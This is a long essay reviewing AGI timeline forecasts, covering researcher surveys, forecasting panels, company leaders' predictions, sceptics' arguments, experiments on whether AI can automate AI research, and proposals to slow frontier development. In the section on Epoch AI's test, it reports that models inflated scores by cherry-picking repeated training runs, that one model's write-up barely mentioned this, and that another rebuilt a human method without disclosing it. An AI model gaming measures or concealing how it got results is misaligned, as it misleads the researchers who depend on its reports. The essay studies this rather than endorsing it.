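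Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people are updating too quickly. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while people who expect AGI to arrive late mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. They think AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect no matter how good the AI researcher is. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection doesn't affect the forecast for the AI researcher, but it is a serious problem for the 35% to 65%, which depends on a conversion that the AI Futures Project itself has called very rough.

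Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses chips to try out ideas, and having more of them speeds up research without any help from AI. Under Cotra's formula, if Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as it would have had on its old trend, the labour uplift needed for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast falls from about 6 to about 3.

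Even the forecast for the AI researcher relies on evidence from well-specified tasks, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but says it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. Choosing which experiment to run is an example of such work, and public models did poorly on a similar task in METR's November update.

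Bottlenecks could also appear later, even if METR is right that none is obvious now. By Amdahl's law, if waiting for a training run takes 5% of a project's time today, it would take about a third once everything else went ten times as fast.

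## Surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and prediction markets

The forecasts so far come from a fairly small circle of people who read one another's work. Surveys and forecasting panels reach thousands of others, most of whom have no model of AI progress to defend. They usually predict later dates for AGI, but on questions about AI's abilities that have since been settled, most of them expected slower progress than occurred.

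### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both questions, they told respondents to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore roles such as juror where being human is an advantage in itself.

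Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The occupations date for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
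| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Jobs are made of tasks, so the dates for tasks and for jobs should be close. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect the world to stay much the same for several generations after AI can do everything better than people and is doing the AI research.

Grace and colleagues could not say what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Working through particular cases may have made automation seem harder. They may also have pictured more physical work, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue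 without major disruption. (The jobs they most often named as likely to be among the last were in computing and mathematics.)

The form of the question affects the forecasts even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which a given probability, such as 50%, would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. For the tasks question, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 gives both forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

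The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys in the date for machines that outperform people at everything is also less informative than it looks. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. But the dates for the 32 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about both times moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers seem to have changed their general outlook much more than their view of what AI would be able to do next.

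In the reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski combined the survey's questions rather than choosing between them, and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range reflects how uncertain the researchers' answers leave the date, but it is too wide to help with most decisions.

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of the people invited had answered, and that researchers who worry less about AI may not have opened the survey. The later journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people's opinions of AI may still have affected whether they took part.

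### The mathematics question

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were 21 months old by then. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054, but AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the month the survey came out.

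OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems on 6 October. djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) expect people to remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed.

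The 28-year figure understates how far off the researchers were. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could build an AI to do it within a year if it chose to, even if no AI had yet done it. The estimate then was 27 years, or about 2050. The 2024 date was a few years later, although reasoning models had begun to arrive in the meantime. The 2023 estimate was also three years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task, which is hard to make sense of.

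Mathematicians were surprised too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their responses to the October announcement. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used one of his favourite techniques, from a paper on the geometry of curved spaces.

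In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected solving a famous mathematics problem to come last of 39 tasks, ten years after wiring a new house. The miss on mathematics shows that their sense of which tasks are hardest for AI can be badly mistaken. It does not show that 2047 is wrong by a similar amount, because about 250 people estimated each task and mathematics is unusually easy to check by computer.

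### The LEAP panel and its date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with top records on short-range forecasting questions, mostly about world politics.

The panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) answered questions between 20 April and 11 May, including whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

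The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

Readers could easily take 2050 for the year by which experts give AGI even odds. But it assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is

80% × 50% = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the figures are medians of many people's separate answers.

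Results are also harder to interpret when panellists are asked to predict what the panel will conclude. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario. But an expert who was sure that the rapid scenario would not happen could still answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to judge otherwise. The institute corrected the wording after criticism that came partly from titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

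The panel expects AI to matter before everyone agrees that it is AGI. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have an impact like that of agriculture or the rise of humans, and a further 35% chance that its impact will be comparable to that of electricity. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of agreement that AI is AGI by 2039.

Superforecasters have moved towards earlier dates. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, reports that in 2022 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2047. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by the same year, though the definitions differ and the forecasters may too. Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Its members know the subject better, but people who choose to specialise in AI are more likely to have had high expectations of it already.

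### Metaculus

Metaculus is often grouped with prediction markets, although its users do not bet money. In March 2025 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By early 2026 their median had moved later, to about 2033, though it was still decades earlier than in 2020. FutureSearch found that several well-known forecasters, including Dario Amodei, had also moved their dates later. But everyone in its comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

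Metaculus's conditions for AGI include tests of robotics as well as mental ability, and Todd thinks this mixture makes the date hard to interpret. An AI could do all of a company's research and still not meet the conditions because it handled physical objects poorly. If robotics lags behind, as the two-minute coffee-making horizon suggests, the Metaculus date will be later than the date for AI that can do any desk job.

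LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, yet its experts' date of 2050 is 17 years later than Metaculus's 2033. Part of the gap may come from LEAP's strict standard and the need for a majority to agree, but much of it probably comes from who answers. The institute recruits its panel, while Metaculus attracts people who already follow AI closely. Sarma and colleagues estimate that wording alone can shift a date by 10 to 15 years under a single definition, so the gap is larger than wording usually explains.

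### Do company leaders know something?

Leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. In March 2025, Todd summarised their forecasts as two to five years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported a range of one to four years from some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies. Both ranges run from about 2027 to 2030, so the forecast dates did not move later between the two summaries.

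These leaders have reason to say that AGI is close, since they need investors, staff and customers to believe it. They also see models months before anyone else. METR's November assessment relied on unreleased models and internal records at Anthropic, and much of the evidence is still secret.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff presumably know more about coming models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to AI companies.

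The leaders' public record is mixed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failed predictions included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's claim that it would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the most extreme.

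Company leaders do better in Todd's broader comparison. He finds that developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long as predicted. Researchers, by contrast, expected to wait about 29 years for a mathematical result that took less than two. If the leaders' AGI dates are wrong by the same factor as their six-month predictions, their forecast of one to four years from early 2026 becomes one to 12 years, or 2027 to 2038. Nobody has tested this correction over periods that long.

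### Scoring the groups

The table sets what each group expected beside what happened. Where Todd gives only a comparison with his own forecast, so does the table.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Most forecasters below Todd's 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and public all averaged well below Todd's 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
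| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | About $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment so far | Most forecasters expected no large effect | No large effect |

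Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. On some questions, though, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, forecasting slightly longer time horizons and an earlier date for AGI.

The time-horizon forecasts show how the panel went wrong. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The forecast of 3.5 hours by the end of December implied 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months. That is one doubling every seven months, which was METR's original trend and slower than models had been improving for two years. Doubling every four months would have given more than six hours. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed, and most of the progress expected for the year had already happened by then.

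Those forecasts may still look accurate in January, but they would deserve little credit for it. Todd's figure for September was about three hours because METR's standard tasks have become too easy for the best models, so the chart has largely stopped recording their progress.

Experts also expected progress to slow. They gave AI even odds of reaching an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so even at seven months per doubling, AI would get there in autumn 2027. The superforecasters said 2028, which fits their short-term forecast much better, and the public said 2037.

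AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from the project's survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The respondents' median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

### From one year to ten

Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks doesn't by itself make their 2030 date for AGI reliable. Predicting a benchmark score one year ahead mostly requires picking the right trend. The date of AGI also depends on whether chips run short, and on whether skill at work that computers can check carries over to work that they can't. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every benchmark for 2027 and still differ by 20 years on when AGI will arrive.

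The misses in the table are not independent either. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose quickly, as did the time horizon, after companies learned to train models to reason. Forecasters who underestimated that one change got all three wrong, so the three misses should not be counted as separate evidence of bad judgment.

Still, forecasters who underestimated progress over one year have some reason to bring their later dates forward. Suppose LEAP's experts expected progress at one doubling every seven months and the true rate is one every four. Their wait of 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to about 14, giving 2040. This crude correction, which assumes that the faster pace will last, makes the date a decade earlier but still ten years after the latest of the company leaders' dates.

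Forecasts about jobs and GDP were much more accurate. Employment usually changes little from one year to the next, so someone who predicts little change will nearly always be right, whatever they think of AI. New technology also takes time to spread. If people use AI for 5.7% of work tasks and it halves the time each one takes, it saves less than 3% of working hours. A gain of that size, built up over the three years since ChatGPT came out, is hard to detect in national statistics.

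People could therefore forecast the economy correctly while misjudging AI. A forecaster who expected few job losses because AI would be weak was correct about the jobs, but the actual reason was slow adoption, so the forecast may fail once adoption catches up with what AI can do.

The Anthropic survey offers some evidence that this matters. More than half of the company's employees think that by 2030 AI will be capable of at least 80% of the work they do now. Only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in each. The two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. If American workers have underestimated AI's capabilities, as the public has on most of the questions above, they are probably too optimistic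 about employment as well.

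## The case for a later arrival

Survey respondents who give late dates for AGI rarely get to explain them, but several critics of short timelines have laid out their reasoning at length. Events since 2025 have fit some of their arguments better than others.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams considers what a sceptic can still reasonably say. He doubts the view that AI will soon do most AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after that. Williams thinks the best arguments against these claims concern only speed and scale, and so are reasons to expect the same changes to come later and more unevenly. He criticises sceptics who deny abilities that AI already has. He notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal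 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

### Learning on the job

A new employee improves for months by making mistakes and remembering the corrections, but a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it loses most of what it learns in one conversation before the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him.

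In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) sharpened the argument by pointing to what AI companies were buying. They were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this effort would be wasted if a model that learns as people do were close, because that model could pick up such skills at work. The spending therefore suggested that the companies didn't expect one soon. However, a company might also pay for the training to have a product to sell in the meantime.

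Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed, saying in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, there is little public sign of one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said in late November that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not do his video editor's job, and that AI was still worse than people at almost everything.

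Even so, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. He thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away at most, and possibly only months. He argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research may not need the ability to ask deep questions. AI has shown little sign of this ability, but it has solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. This helps mathematicians only up to a point, because they want understanding as well as proofs, but an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why.

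On this view, AI with narrow skill at AI research could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and one result would be AI that learns as people do. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so progress would be about six times as fast as before. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was a little under twice as fast.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that AI researchers can improve training data without expertise in other fields. He and a Princeton student compared public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs.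 Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text.

That partly answers Tadepalli's worry that AI will need slow-to-collect data from other fields. But it covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning now takes more than half of training compute. Knowledge of law or accounting enters through the practice environments for reinforcement learning, which Patel himself had used as evidence for a long wait.

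### Which barriers have fallen?

François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, has long argued that language models are the wrong approach to AGI. He once said that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated the remark in October as a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. If Chollet is right, AGI needs new ideas, and 80,000 Hours (2025) counted the time it might take to find them among the best reasons to expect AGI later.

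Chollet's ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people find manageable but that a model cannot solve by recalling its training data, because each puzzle has its own rules to work out. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its interactive environments, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

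Models can now largely do what Chollet built his tests to measure, which is to work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle on the spot. They took eight months to reach that point on the latest version. The obstacle Patel describes remains, because a model still does not get better at a job over months of doing it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a different objection, that systems which learn patterns from data stay unreliable. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has proved a poor forecast, and Williams cites such predictions as an example of what a responsible sceptic avoids. But AI systems are still unreliable. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed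 few new ideas. It expected 90% success only on tasks that take people hours or days, which are at least a hundred times shorter.

How much a model's failures matter depends on whether they can be caught in time to try again. If a test can show whether a program is correct, a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and the failures matter little. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a model that looks after a patient for six months. That model gets only one attempt, and people may notice a mistake too late to fix it.

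Many researchers shared the sceptics' doubts about current methods. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. The computer scientist Cal Newport still thinks so, and in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) he denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligent AI. But the survey result is compatible with AGI by 2030, because the companies are also developing new methods. One of these, reinforcement learning on written reasoning, produced much of the progress since 2024. The result would support a late date only if the new methods needed for AGI also took a long time to find.

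### A claim about use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have the best-known argument that AI's effects will take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as an important technology like electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect the later stages to move only as fast as institutions can adapt. A hospital has to test a new system, retrain its staff and settle who is liable before it can rely on a model, even if the model has been able to do the work for years.

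The essay's claim is about when AI changes the economy, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI in 2028. The lack of a large effect on employment or GDP so far fits the claim, but citing the essay as a forecast of late AGI goes beyond what it claims.

Slow adoption would delay AGI only indirectly. AI companies pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue, so training compute would grow more slowly if customers took much longer to adopt AI. Models might also get less practice at messy work, and much of the evidence about how to do such work comes from doing it. Neither effect is visible yet in the revenue figures. Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't stop an AI company from automating its own research.

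### Erdil's 2040

Ege Erdil accepts that AI could eventually make the economy grow explosively, but he expects this to take much longer than Kokotajlo does. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel's podcast that they expected full automation in 2045 or later. They argued that enormous increases in computing power over the previous decade had produced fairly few new abilities, such as playing games, using language and reasoning. An AI that could replace a remote worker would need several more, including staying coherent over long projects and handling images and video as well as text. Computing power could grow by only a few more factors of ten before it used up a noticeable share of the world economy, so they expected the remaining abilities to arrive more slowly.

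Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If he means the same event as in his previous forecast, his date has moved at least five years earlier in 19 months.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over what both call a software-only singularity. This is a feedback loop in which AI keeps finding better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, with roughly fixed data from the real world, until about ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear quickly.

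Both men said the difference between those probabilities wasn't huge, although it moves the median by more than a decade. Suppose that Erdil gives the explosion a 20% chance by the end of 2028 and that it would bring full automation with it. For his overall median to be 2040, the slower path needs a 37.5% chance of getting there by then:

20% + 80% × 37.5% = 50%

If he raised the 20% to 50% and changed nothing else, his median would move from 2040 to the end of 2028. Someone with a late median can therefore still take an early explosion quite seriously, and one persuasive piece of evidence could make that median 12 years earlier.

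METR's assessment doesn't quite provide that evidence, because Anthropic's pace of progress had only about doubled, while ten years of progress in six months would be 20 times the usual pace. The doubling makes the early part of the loop more believable, but it doesn't show whether the loop would continue for long without more chips. Williams would also give the largest and fastest transformation in history a low probability before looking at the evidence. It is hard to decide how low, since the people who gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance presumably thought that was sensible.

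Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Two years ago, these would have been bold predictions from an optimist. They are also easy to check, unlike a median forecast of 2040.

### Can AI do the research, or only the engineering?

The loop that Erdil doubts can start only if AI can do AI research. In mid-2026 two groups tested whether models could do this by giving them real research problems and plenty of computing power.

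In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would any submission.

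The agents did all of the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken, but dropped them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished early with more than half their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, where a good researcher might have started again. The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

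The experiment has obvious weaknesses. It used only two papers, and the reviewers, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), the team's shorter account, complained that the experiment tested the agent software as much as the model. Kirgis and colleagues had already partly addressed this by repeating one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, which produced nearly all the same failures. They also admit that some team members are known for doubting an intelligence explosion, and say they recruited collaborators who disagree.

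AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review, but this is weak evidence against the result because acceptance depends partly on chance. In two experiments, NeurIPS had two committees separately review the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

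Epoch AI's test had a clearer target. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would match a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither had seen the human paper, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods it already knew. Its technique also slowed training, so the figure fell to 15% when training time was held equal. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

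Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will average 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' logs show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them.

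This counts against Patel's argument, because the task had the kind of measurable goal that he says makes AI research suitable for AI. The models mostly found ways to improve the measured number without making the progress it was meant to measure. Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Writing code that runs, which the agents in the other experiment did well, is evidently easier than getting a new training method to work.

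A third test also supports a later arrival. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. Each model had 12 hours per challenge and had to design its own experiments and measures.

The evidence of a real speed-up comes from inside the companies. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading labs now coded entirely through AI. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that, among the tenth of its researchers who use AI most, use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Their use may have grown faster than the benefit they got from it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is better evidence, because it is based on how quickly the models improved.

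These findings are consistent if AI is now very good at engineering but poor at independent research. People can choose the experiments and have AI run many more of them, so research speeds up well before AI could do it alone. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, predicts superhuman engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Progress would then be limited by the supply of good ideas. Clark concedes in Import AI that there is little evidence that AI has the kind of insight that changes a field.

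On capability, which they treat separately from adoption, Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress where a computer can check the result, such as making models cheaper to run, but doubt that this progress will spread to AI research as a whole. Patel's best reply is that people have advanced deep learning for 15 years with little new theory, by trying things and keeping what worked, so perhaps AI doesn't need much insight to do the same.

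Nobody has settled this question, and the experiments will go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues used models from before the autumn, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier. Epoch AI has since divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Repeating those ratings would show whether AI's ability to choose and judge experiments is catching up with its coding, or whether AI is still improving only at engineering.

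### Slowing down on purpose

AGI could also arrive later because people choose to delay it. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, adding that progress would "still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He announced the first steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Parekh points out that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

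The next day the AI Futures Project published estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The table shows the medians from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the ranges around them are wide.

| Measure | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the intelligence explosion | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
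| 60–90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those weeks with the same chips and the AI they already have, and they can apply what they learn to the next model. The waiting period affects the feedback loop because each new model starts helping with research later.

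Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of the explosion and dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but that overstates the delay because research continues with the previous model during each wait.

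The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggest setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

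Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text. If so, companies could obey the limit and AGI might still arrive almost as soon as it would have without one.

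None of this has pushed the forecasts much later so far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks companies or governments may well slow it, which would make the dates later. The forecasts themselves make a slowdown more likely, because a government that expects a 2027 arrival has more reason to intervene than one that expects 2040.

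The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones in the summer. If American companies paused for much longer than that without an agreement with China, the date of AGI would depend on how fast Chinese companies could progress with fewer chips.

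## Deriving a biorisk threshold timeline from an AGI timeline

Some forecasters use an AGI date to estimate when a particular danger will arrive. Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures, did this for biological weapons in *AI and Biological Risk* (2025), shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. He dated four biorisk thresholds, levels of AI capability at which help with biological weapons would substantially raise the risk. He derived only the last of the four dates from an AGI forecast.

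### Who gets help, and with what

Ånestrand sorts AI's help by who receives it and whether the work involves new research. Basic support requires no advanced research, as when someone wants a weapon that already exists. Advanced support is help with the research behind a new weapon. "Novice" here means someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree.

| Threshold | Nearest company thresholds | Median date | Basis for the date |
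|---|---|---|---|
| Basic support for experts | None | Already passed by mid-2025 | Test scores, experts' everyday use of AI and a statement by OpenAI |
| Basic support for novices | Anthropic's CBRN-3, OpenAI's High | Late 2025 | Statements by both companies that their models were close or might be there |
| Advanced support for experts | Anthropic's CBRN-4, OpenAI's Critical | Late 2026 | METR's time horizon for software |
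| Advanced support for novices | None | Early 2028 | Ånestrand's AGI median of 2028 |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Under the companies' 2025 rules, as Ånestrand summarises them, a model reached CBRN-3 or High when it could substantially help novices create or obtain dangerous weapons. CBRN-4 and Critical covered helping experts with new threats. A model that reached CBRN-3 or CBRN-4 required the stricter safeguards of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 or 4, respectively.

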